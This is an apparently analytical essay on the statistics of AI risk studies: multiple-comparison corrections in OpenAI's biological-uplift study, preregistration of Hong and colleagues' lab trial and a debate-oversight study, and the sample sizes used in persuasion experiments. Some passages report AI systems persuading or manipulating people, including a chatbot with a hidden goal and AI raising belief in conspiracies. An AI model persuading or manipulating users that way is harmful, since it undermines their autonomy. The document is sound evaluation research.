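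He was right that a single overall test would have been defensible. Accuracy was the natural measure of whether GPT-4 helped people find correct information, and it was the first result OpenAI discussed. Correcting for the ten accuracy comparisons alone gives a threshold of 0.005. Correcting across all five metrics lowers it to 0.001, so the test for accuracy becomes stricter, oddly, partly because OpenAI also timed people and asked how hard they found the work. The stricter threshold also fits poorly with OpenAI's own view that missed risks may do far more harm than false alarms.

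But several tests could have been the "obvious" one. OpenAI could have tested total accuracy among the experts, among the students or in both cohorts together. If AI had no effect and an analyst picked whichever of those three looked best, the false-positive rate would be about 11% instead of 5%. Completeness was another candidate, since it rose almost as much as accuracy among experts and more than accuracy among students.

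Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the results would have been significant without the correction. This claim is broader than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coin flips all landing the same way, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and called the result significant even by that crude measure. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because the same 50 experts did every task. If chance put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, they could have raised its results on all five. The probability that all five differences would favour GPT-4 by luck is about 1 in 10 if the correlation between tasks is 0.3, and 1 in 6 if it is 0.5.

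The same problem affects a remark Marcus quotes from a colleague, who expected a "massively significant" overall effect because nine of ten comparisons pointed the same way. Ten independent coin flips would produce at least nine heads about 1% of the time, but these ten comparisons came from two sets of people, so they weren't independent.

Marcus also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts reached the cut-off with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and said that experts were four times as likely to succeed with it. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. Barnard's test, which OpenAI used for these counts and which is usually less conservative, gives about 0.12. Both p-values are too low, because Marcus chose this task after seeing the results for all five.

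### Why nobody can settle the choice afterwards

A single uncorrected test has a 5% error rate only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the scores looked like, because the rate depends on how the test is chosen. Marcus already knew that accuracy had risen when he named total accuracy as the obvious test. He might well have named it anyway, but we cannot tell from the data which test he would have named if completeness had risen instead.

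The same reasoning applies to OpenAI. If a company decides to correct for 50 comparisons after seeing a worrying total, it has in effect chosen its conclusion. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and Marcus did not accuse it of that. But in its account, OpenAI does not mention a plan dated before the data came in that would rule this out.

The total-accuracy result is therefore best treated as a reason for another study. Marcus proposed one with more experts and a single preregistered test, without a Bonferroni correction. Until such a study is run, it is reasonable to conclude that the research version of GPT-4 probably helped experts somewhat with these written tasks. OpenAI similarly wrote that access to that version may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

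### One-sided tests

OpenAI and Hong et al. both used one-sided tests. These tests suit the question of whether AI helps people do dangerous work, and they need fewer participants than two-sided tests.

A one-sided test for benefit cannot detect harm. If nobody with AI had completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, the p-value would have been 1. This matters little when the only question is whether a model raises the risk of misuse. But it would be a serious problem in an oversight experiment, where an AI adviser can easily make judges less accurate, so a two-sided test is the better default there.

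The choice of test may also have mattered for OpenAI's total-accuracy result. If that result came from a one-sided test with a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05, it would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Eight out of ten

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, because an average gain doesn't show whether anyone did well enough to be dangerous. In principle only a 10 meant success, but OpenAI considered scores close to 10 concerning too. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each person reached 8. The gain among experts was moderately large by this measure, but again not significant.

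A cut-off discards much of the information in a score. With a cut-off of 8, an improvement from 7 to 8 counts as a success, but an improvement from 2 to 7 doesn't count at all. If scores follow a bell curve and AI shifts everyone up slightly, a cut-off at the middle keeps about 64% of the information about the shift, and one that only 10% of people reach keeps about 34%. On the task that Marcus singled out, 5 of 50 experts (10%) reached 8, so counting successes among the 25 people in each arm was about as informative as averaging the scores of eight or nine.

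Marcus objected to cut-offs for this reason, although his coin-flip argument and his four-to-one comparison both rely on a cut-off. Walsh pointed out that the accuracy scores already discarded information. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with one early mistake could score much like someone who found nothing. OpenAI's reason for the rule was that failing a basic step would prevent success at later ones.

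A cut-off is still useful when it marks a real boundary, or when AI might help a few people greatly and most people not at all. But researchers need to choose it in advance, because each additional cut-off they try is another chance of a false positive. OpenAI reported similar results with cut-offs of 7 and 8, which is mildly reassuring. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were of little use because very few people scored that high on four of the five tasks.

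### What other researchers do

Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across their four secondary outcomes, which were success rates on individual tasks. They argued that a correction would be too conservative because each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Testing distinct skills does not reduce this risk, and may bring it closer to 19% by making the tests more independent. The argument does justify treating each test as the answer to a separate question, provided readers give all four answers equal attention. That is difficult when one result looks better than the rest, and the abstract singles out cell culture.

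A correction would have changed little here. The cell-culture result for everyone randomized was not significant even without one (p = 0.059). The result for people who kept attending was significant (p = 0.025), but a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would have raised its p-value to 0.10. Hong and colleagues also tested whether several characteristics, such as experience in biology, changed how much AI helped with cell culture. The lowest of the four p-values they reported was 0.12, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance 40% of the time.

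Proposals for the field differ on how strict statistical tests should be. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections for studies of harmful uses, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a p-value below 0.005 before researchers make a new claim about AI's effects, but allows a looser threshold for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. It also asks researchers to name in advance a single primary outcome, or a composite with justified weights.

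For a two-sided test with 80% power, the stricter threshold requires 70% more people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take 333 people per arm instead of 196. Few uplift studies could recruit that many, and choosing a primary outcome in advance already addresses much of the problem the threshold is meant to solve.

The two proposals agree that researchers should publish exact p-values along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for both raw and corrected p-values, which the personality study reported. A corrected value alone can hide a much lower raw value. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, an adjusted p-value of 1.0 was about 0.14 before adjustment. If OpenAI had published both p-values for total accuracy in each cohort, with a confidence interval for each gain, readers could have seen how much of the dispute was about the evidence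 and how much was about the correction.

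## Preregistration and departures from the plan

OpenAI and Marcus could disagree about the right test because OpenAI's account mentions no plan made before the data came in. Preregistration creates a dated record of the planned analysis. A record naming either a single test of total accuracy or a correction for 50 comparisons would have shown which test to judge the study by. Preregistration gives more protection when the record is specific and readers can compare it with what the researchers did.

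### Four kinds of plan

A short registration is a form of about a page on which researchers state their hypothesis, main outcome, sample size and main test. A website such as AsPredicted stores the form with a date, so readers can compare it with the paper. If researchers registered success at three tasks as the main outcome but later present success at one task as the original aim, readers can find out. Readers can also see that the sample is smaller than planned if researchers registered 400 participants but stopped at 250 because the result had just become significant.

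A one-page preregistration still leaves many choices open. For example, "We will compare accuracy between the arms" allows at least eight analyses, because the comparison could use a t-test or a rank test, include or exclude people who failed an attention check, and adjust for education or not.

A full analysis plan removes most of this freedom by specifying the exact test, who counts in the analysis, how to treat dropouts and missing data, and any correction for multiple comparisons, ideally with the code. These choices can affect the result even when nobody is looking for a particular answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in which independent researchers reanalysed published data from the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but closely matched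 its estimate only 34% of the time. Such differences would be a serious problem for a trial that compares its estimate with a safety threshold.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever the result, which keeps null results from going unpublished. Reviewers can object to a small sample while there is still time to enlarge it. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, many registered reports must have 95% power. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at that power would take about 325 people per arm, compared with 196 at 80% power.

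A sealed registration is a dated plan that stays private, at least for a while. The researchers can deposit it with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone altered the text. Once opened, the plan gives the same protection as a public one of equal detail. With hashes alone, a team could seal several plans and open only the one that suits the result. A third party that holds every plan can prevent this.

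None of these makes a weak measure valid or a small sample informative. Reviewers of a registered report may catch either problem, but they can share the researchers' mistaken assumptions. Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial and its primary outcome, but still observed only nine successes.

### Stopping when the result is significant

Suppose AI has no effect, and researchers test for one after 100 participants. If the result isn't significant, they recruit another 100 and test all 200. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chances don't simply add up to 10%, because the second test includes the first 100 people, and in about 1.7% of trials both tests would be significant. The chance that at least one is significant is therefore

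5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3%.

More looks at the data raise it further. These figures assume equal numbers of new participants between looks and a two-sided 5% threshold at each look.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Researchers who could recruit without limit and kept testing for significance would eventually get a significant result even if the AI system had no effect. Stopping early also exaggerates real effects, for the same reason that small trials do.

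Researchers can still look at the data early if they plan for it. With two equally spaced looks, a significance threshold of about 2.9% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. An early look could be valuable in a trial of dangerous skills, where a clear early answer would be a reason not to train any more people.

Hong and colleagues had little opportunity for this kind of error because they randomized all 153 participants in a single batch and the trial ended on a set date after eight weeks.

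### What researchers have put on record

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their study of people judging AI debates, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, and published a list of their departures from the plan. The table compares their record with three others.

| Study | Registered, and where | Sample size fixed in advance | Primary outcome fixed in advance | Departures disclosed |
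|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial | Yes, in two entries on AsPredicted | Yes, a target of 160 | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, debate study | Yes, on the Open Science Framework | Yes, 400 | Yes | Yes, in an appendix |
| Anthropic, virology trials with experts | Thresholds preregistered, according to Anthropic | — | Thresholds for scores and critical failures | Yes, a changed threshold |
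| OpenAI, 100-person study | None found | — | None found | — |

"None found" means OpenAI's account mentions no such plan, although one may exist. A dash marks an unresolved point. Studies not in the table may also have been registered.

Anthropic's change to its threshold for critical failures shows why dates matter. Anthropic published the lower threshold in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, where it did not affect the verdict. Two months later, the threshold decided the verdict on Claude Mythos Preview. Readers would have had good reason to suspect that Anthropic changed the threshold to clear Mythos Preview if the change had first appeared with that result. The earlier date makes this much less plausible, though it doesn't prove that the new threshold is right.

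A plan that sets a threshold is incomplete unless it also fixes the number of participants. Otherwise, a company can keep recruiting until the average falls on the side of the threshold it prefers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but its groups were so small that one more participant could change a close result.

### Amendments to the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began any activities. They registered the full analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before they learned which arm each participant had been in. They also wrote the analysis code before unblinding.

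The first registration also covered the random assignment. An independent statistician assigned the arms using numbers from a public randomness beacon, a service of the US standards agency NIST that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. Because the registration specified in advance which times would be used, nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a favourable assignment.

Blinding makes the late registration of the analysis plan less of a problem. By then the researchers could know that few people were succeeding, but not whether those people had AI. A change made with only that knowledge can make a trial more or less sensitive, or change what it measures, but nobody can choose it to favour a particular result. Two coordinators knew the assignments, but they had no part in designing the study, assessing results or analysing data, and staff assessed samples from both arms mixed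 together.

The main test in the plan changed from a z-test to Fisher's exact test, because the z-test relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. This was the right correction, though it made an effect harder to detect. The cell culture result would have been significant under the z-test but was not under Fisher's test. The primary outcome was not significant under either test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.76 under Fisher's test and about 0.64 under the z-test.

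The researchers also amended several success criteria:

- **A yield requirement in cloning.** They lowered it before anyone had submitted a sample, to match the capacity of the kit they supplied. With no results to look at, this was harmless.
- **The warm-up task.** On the second day, after few people had passed, they added an easier standard that let participants move on to the main tasks. The same rule applied to both arms, so it did not favour either. It did change the question slightly, from how AI helps people who have mastered a basic skill to how it helps a broader group.
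- **Virus production.** After the trial ended but before unblinding, they cut the required amount to a fifth of the original. They explained that participants had received only small volumes of material, and matched the new standard to what their own staff achieved.

The change to the standard for virus production deserves the most scrutiny because it came after the work was done and affected the primary outcome. It could only add successes, so at most nine people would have completed all three core tasks under the original standard. The amendment would have hidden the largest benefit of AI if the original standard had disqualified all five successful people in the internet arm and none of the four in the AI arm. Even then, Fisher's test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.06, which is not significant.

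The z-test that the researchers first registered would give a p-value of 0.02 for the same numbers. Under the original standard and test, the result would therefore have been significant in that extreme case and if three of the four people in the AI arm had qualified, but in no other case. The two amendments are very unlikely to have changed the conclusion, and the extreme case mainly shows why a z-test is a poor choice for so few successes.

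*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting results under both the original and the revised criteria after such changes. Readers then don't have to rely on this kind of reasoning.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors argues that forecasts registered in advance were a useful reference point because the result surprised most experts and superforecasters. Several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. Without the forecasts, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone expected novices to struggle.

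### Departures in a 2026 debate study

Liu and colleagues explain each departure from their plan. Some could not plausibly have created a false result. They cut the bonus for a correct verdict from $1 to $0.50 to save money, which may have reduced participants' effort, but equally across conditions. They also reported effects in percentage points instead of odds ratios. Percentage points are easier to understand, but reporting both would have let readers compare the result directly with the plan.

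The researchers registered a plan to exclude people who failed a comprehension check, but they didn't describe the check. In the study, people had to pass one before they could start. This is an improvement because the researchers assigned debates only after the check, so excluding people who failed it couldn't make the groups less comparable.

Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 people who finished. Two had failed a question about the story, and the other 29 had read faster than 400 words per minute, a limit that was not in the registration.

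Excluding 7% of a sample can make a result easily explained by chance look like a solid finding. Suppose, as an invented example, that 210 of 400 judges (52.5%) choose the side the researchers predicted, which gives a p-value of 0.32. If the researchers then drop 29 judges who all chose the other side, the share rises to 210 of 371 (56.6%) and the p-value falls to about 0.01.

There are reasons to doubt that anything like this happened. Liu and colleagues took the limit from published research on typical reading speeds, so they didn't simply search for a convenient number. The planned assignments also imply that they excluded 7% of people who saw a manipulated debate and 10% of people who saw an ordinary one, which is not a large difference. Still, the website let people move on at up to 600 words per minute, so someone could follow every instruction and still be excluded. The best check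 is to repeat the main analysis with the 29 people included.

The study also paused more often than planned. The researchers registered one pause, after the first 20 of 400 participants, but they stopped to check the data after 20, 80 and 160. They said the checks were meant to catch problems with data quality, and they recruited all 400 people as planned, so there is no sign of optional stopping. If they had tested the hypothesis at each pause and stopped at the first significant result, the false-positive rate would have been about 15%. With only the registered pause, it would have been about 10%. A registration should therefore specify what researchers will check during a pause, as well as when they will pause.

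Finally, they changed the hypotheses. They split the second into two, about whether each kind of bias has an effect and whether the effects differ in size. Splitting a hypothesis creates more tests and so more chances of a false positive, but readers can see the split and allow for it. They had the data to test the third hypothesis, that people and AI judges would differ, but dropped it because they considered it less central to the paper.

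Dropping a registered hypothesis is harder to excuse than changing a scale or a bonus. Researchers are often suspected of leaving out whatever didn't work, and outsiders cannot check a judgement that a question has become less interesting. Reporting the planned comparison in an appendix would have removed the doubt with little extra work. Still, readers know there was a third hypothesis only because the study was registered and its departures from the plan were listed.

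### Registering a trial that has to stay secret

A public plan for a trial of dangerous skills could reveal which tasks the researchers consider most important and how they measure success. Companies may also want to keep an unreleased model confidential. Paskov and colleagues add that even published trials often omit important details of their methods for safety reasons. For the three studies in their interviews that nobody expected to publish, outsiders cannot compare the results with the plan or with anything else.

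Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes, such as those in the United States and the United Kingdom, host a secure registration service. Researchers would deposit their plans in a restricted-access repository, and independent experts would review the methods before data collection began. Authorized auditors could later compare the plans with the results. The institutes would also keep secure registries of results from different developers.

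This would combine the secrecy of a sealed registration with the early review of a registered report. An institute that holds every plan would also notice if a company opened only the convenient one or never reported on a registered trial, both of which are weaknesses of private plans. The public would still have to trust the institute, and a company could avoid scrutiny by not registering a trial unless a regulator or funder required registration.

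Much of a plan doesn't need to be secret. The number of participants, the statistical test, the exclusion rules and the size of effect that would change a decision reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. A company could publish these and seal only the description of the tasks. Hong and colleagues went further by using harmless materials, asking an advisory board to assess the risks of publication, and publishing both their registration appendix and their analysis plan.

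Time is a more practical obstacle. According to the METR post, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the laboratory trial took a four-person team more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The post proposes running separate in-depth trials about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. Regular trials would also make registration easier, because an institute could review a design once and approve small changes for later rounds. A company could register most of a plan before the model exists, since the outcome, sample size and threshold need not depend on which model it tests.

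### What the proposed standards require

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on new AI models. Under one of them, a report must at least state which results would have led to a different conclusion about risk. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer had registered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. In a hypothetical example, a company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that a gain of at least 30 percentage points among novices would count towards a higher risk rating.

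STREAM's preregistration criterion rewards developers for disclosing whether they preregistered, so a company that says it did not can still get full credit. This makes sense for a transparency standard, but a high score doesn't mean that a company committed to anything in advance. STREAM also mainly covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for AI models. For uplift studies, it gives only preliminary advice, including a list of registries and of reporting guidelines from medicine.

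*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials with people, and they are considerably stricter. Under these guidelines, researchers should register the study in a public registry before it begins, publish the full protocol and analysis plan with a history of changes, and document each departure as it happens. They should fix the scoring criteria in advance, register any rule for after-the-fact exclusion of participants, and report the results with and without those exclusions. Before making the strongest claims, they should also have an independent party confirm that the registration was complete and came before data collection.

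By these rules, the two registered studies did well on disclosure but less well on following the plan. Hong and colleagues changed a scoring criterion after the trial, and Liu and colleagues used an unregistered exclusion rule. Both had understandable reasons, which suggests that even careful teams will need to make some changes, so a workable standard has to focus on how researchers handle them.

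There is little evidence that researchers have adopted the 33 new guidelines, and good practice in these two studies doesn't show that either team was following them. Hong and colleagues say they met CONSORT, a long-established reporting standard for medical trials, and they finished their trial before the guidelines appeared. Nobody has yet piloted the guidelines or tested whether following them improves research. The paper that proposes them recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or inform policy. It compares them to an earlier set of open-science guidelines that took a decade of use and revision to reach their current form.

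### Whether registration changes results

The best evidence on preregistration comes from other fields. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications of doubtful findings. But the gap is so large that selective analysis and publication probably explain much of it.

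Preregistration seems to do little to reduce p-hacking unless it includes a complete analysis plan. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in leading economics journals. Registered trials showed about as much sign of p-hacking as unregistered ones, but trials that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. The researchers did not assign trials to have plans, so more careful teams may be more likely to write them. Even so, the result is a good reason to give little credit to the word "preregistered" on its own, and to check whether the plan fixed the sample size, the test and the exclusion rules.

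## Large samples and small effects in persuasion experiments

A large sample can be impractical even when it is preregistered. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people each had up to 156 hours of sessions, or up to about 24,000 hours in total. A persuasion experiment that takes 20 minutes per person could test about 72,000 people in the same number of hours.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, reports three preregistered experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Samples this large are more practical in persuasion studies because participants take part from home, and a 20-minute session costs £4 at a typical rate of £12 an hour. Chatting about a topic like housing policy doesn't teach participants dangerous skills, so researchers don't need to vet them or supervise them in a laboratory.

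The average AI condition moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. The researchers also estimated how far the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people. They predicted each conversation's effect with a statistical model fitted to other conversations, then measured an actual effect of 15.9 points in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Picking the best of many conditions would have exaggerated the estimate, because chance usually inflates the largest result.

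With samples this large, chance is rarely the main problem. But a large sample doesn't correct for a misleading control group or for participants dropping out partway, and it can make a very small effect statistically significant.

### Asking the same question twice

Asking people's opinion before the conversation as well as after it makes the estimate more precise, as a skills test does before an uplift trial. Supporters and opponents of a policy may start 80 points apart, and without the first measurement that difference would hide a shift of a few points.

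Researchers can subtract the first answer from the second, or predict the second answer from the first with a regression. If the two answers correlate at r within each arm, subtraction multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − r), and regression multiplies it by 1 − r².

| Correlation between answers | Sample needed with subtraction | Sample needed with regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
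| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |

Subtracting the first answer from the second makes the estimate less precise when the correlation between them is below 0.5, because it adds the noise of the first answer to the noise of the second. Regression avoids this by giving a weakly related first answer little weight. Opinions measured minutes apart are usually highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, regression with 1,000 people per arm gives an estimate as precise as one from about 2,800 per arm who answer only once.

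The objection is that answering the first question may change the second answer. People who have just committed to a number may stick to it, which would make the AI look less persuasive. Or they may guess what the study is about and shift their answer in the direction they think the researchers want, which would make the AI look more persuasive. Comparison with a control group that answers twice removes any shift caused by repetition alone, but not a shift caused by a wish to please that arises only after someone has heard an argument.

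Researchers could test whether asking the first question changes the AI's effect by randomly letting some people skip it and comparing the effect in the two groups. But detecting a difference between the groups' effects would take a much larger sample than detecting the effect itself.

### Why moderators need so many people

A moderator is anything that changes the size of an effect, and statisticians call the change an interaction. If N people are split evenly between an AI arm and a control arm, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the AI's effect is 2σ/√N.

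To find out whether the effect differs between younger and older people, researchers have to estimate it separately in each group, with half the sample each time. This multiplies each standard error by √2. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies it by √2 again, so the standard error doubles from 2σ/√N to 4σ/√N. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. If 400 people are enough to detect the average effect, an interaction half its size requires 6,400.

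Studying personalization can require somewhat fewer participants. Control participants hear no argument that could be tailored to them, so researchers can compare personalized and generic AI conversations directly. If half the sample is in the control arm and the rest is split evenly between the two kinds of conversation, detecting a gain from personalization half the size of the main effect takes eight times as many people as detecting the main effect itself.

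Personalization seems to increase persuasion by far less than half. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect. The interval implies a minimum detectable effect of 0.3 points. If most of the study's 91,000 persuasive conversations contributed to the personalization comparison, a similar study with 2,000 conversations could reliably detect only gains of about 2 points or more. It would have 9% power to detect a true gain of 0.43 points, and any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least three times the true gain.

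Small effects help explain why the literature appears to conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive. Most experiments could not detect a gain of half a point, so neither result shows that personalization does nothing, but both are evidence against a large effect.

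*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known positive result. In its preregistered experiment, 900 participants took part in 600 short debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent (interval 26% to 161%) than those who debated a person without it. When GPT-4 did not have the information, the odds were 22% higher than in the same comparison group (interval −16% to +77%).

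Only the first result is significant, but that alone doesn't show that personalization helped. Salvi and colleagues also compared the two results directly and got a p-value of 0.04. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 for personalization. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.02 to 2.2, so the true gain could be large or close to zero.

They also concluded that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. This is an interaction effect, because it compares how much the information helped GPT-4 with how much it helped human debaters. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a ratio of 1.8 between the two benefits, with an interval from about 1 to 3. The evidence is borderline, as expected with 50 debates in each of 12 conditions.

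Their headline figure, that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is also easy to misread. It is the odds ratio of 1.81 converted to a probability (1.81 ÷ 2.81), and it excludes cases where GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive.

A good design can reduce the sample needed to study a moderator. In a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct an economic misconception each participant held. Warning people that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. Everyone had the conversation, so the researchers could directly compare people who saw the warning with those who saw a neutral message. If each group had had its own no-conversation control, the warning's effect would have been estimated as an interaction,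 and detecting an interaction of that size takes about 50 times the sample needed to detect the main effect of the conversation.

### What the chatbot competes with

The strongest persuasion experiments of 2026 compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three measured attitudes to ten UK policies. Control participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

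| Human persuaders | Number | AI's advantage in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 4.6-point gap comes from pooling the AI results from all three studies. Comparing the debaters only with the AI in their own study gives a gap of 6.0 points. The second figure is easier to interpret because randomization makes arms comparable within a study, but not across studies run months apart.

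The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them. The gap to the AI in that study was 4.1 points (interval 2.5 to 5.7). When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, the gap fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The normal AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Comparing the two is useful for judging the risk from political chatbots, since nobody will slow down a real chatbot to match people. To test whether AI argues better than people word for word, the relevant comparison is with the AI whose length and speed were restricted. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

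In other studies, the arms differ in more ways. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the human advocate appeared in a video lasting 30 to 60 seconds, while a chatbot conversation could last 500 seconds. An advantage for the chatbot could come from better arguments or from more time. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies and 10,101 people, gave its control group static information cards. Comparing the cards with a manipulative chatbot measures the effects of conversation and manipulation together. A second AI arm helps separate them, because its model had the same kind of hidden goal but was not instructed to use manipulative tactics.

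Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants' opinions tended to move towards their assigned side. The study's odds ratios compare one opponent with another, so they don't measure how far GPT-4's arguments would move someone who had not just spent ten minutes arguing against them.

A small control group can also make a ratio of two effects unreliable. In the fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, hence the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The 14.7-pence difference is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could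 have been as small as 1.5 pence. Calculated from the published intervals, the ratio ranges from about 2 to 12.

### Who leaves before the end

People who dislike an argument may close the browser before answering the final question. If this happens more often in one arm than another, which is called differential attrition, it can bias the comparison.

In each of the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left after being matched with a partner and before giving a final answer. In the first two studies, fewer people left the AI and control arms than the human arms. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which estimate how much the result could change if the extra people who stayed in one arm were the most extreme cases.

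Suppose 97% of people stay in the AI arm and 95% in the human arm. To get the lower bound, the method removes the most persuaded 2% of those remaining in the AI arm, so that both arms retain the same share, and recalculates the difference. Removing the least persuaded 2% instead gives the upper bound. If changes in attitude follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, each bound is about 0.8 points from the original estimate. The method assumes that nobody is more likely to stay in the human arm than in the AI arm. In the actual studies, AI was still more persuasive at both bounds.

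A bias of 0.8 points is minor when the effect is 5 points, but it would be nearly twice the size of the personalization effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out of that study, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion. That assumption is cautious if the dropouts were mildly persuaded, but not if the argument annoyed them and moved them the other way.

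### Whether the change lasts and matters

In 2024, Anthropic found that single written arguments by its best model were about as persuasive as those by people. Later experiments used conversations, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found more persuasive than a static message. Costello and colleagues had already used conversations in 2024 to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 21%, and the reduction persisted two months later. By 2026, Costello and others had shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt such beliefs.

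Changes in political attitudes seem to be less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 people from the attitude studies replied, about two thirds of the original group.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
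|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to +1.9 |

AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4), but most of both effects had faded. The follow-up was not preregistered. Similar shares of people returned from the AI and human arms, which is reassuring, but those who returned may still have differed from those who did not. In the donation study, the difference between AI and canvassers was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

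Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that lasted were real. The other 11 points could reflect sincere changes of mind that faded, or partly an attempt to please the researchers, and the follow-up can't distinguish between these. The donations are better evidence that the immediate effect was real, since they cost participants money.

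Even a lasting change in attitude may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, showed that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. The preregistered experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) tested persuasion in a more electoral setting by having AI advocate for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland.

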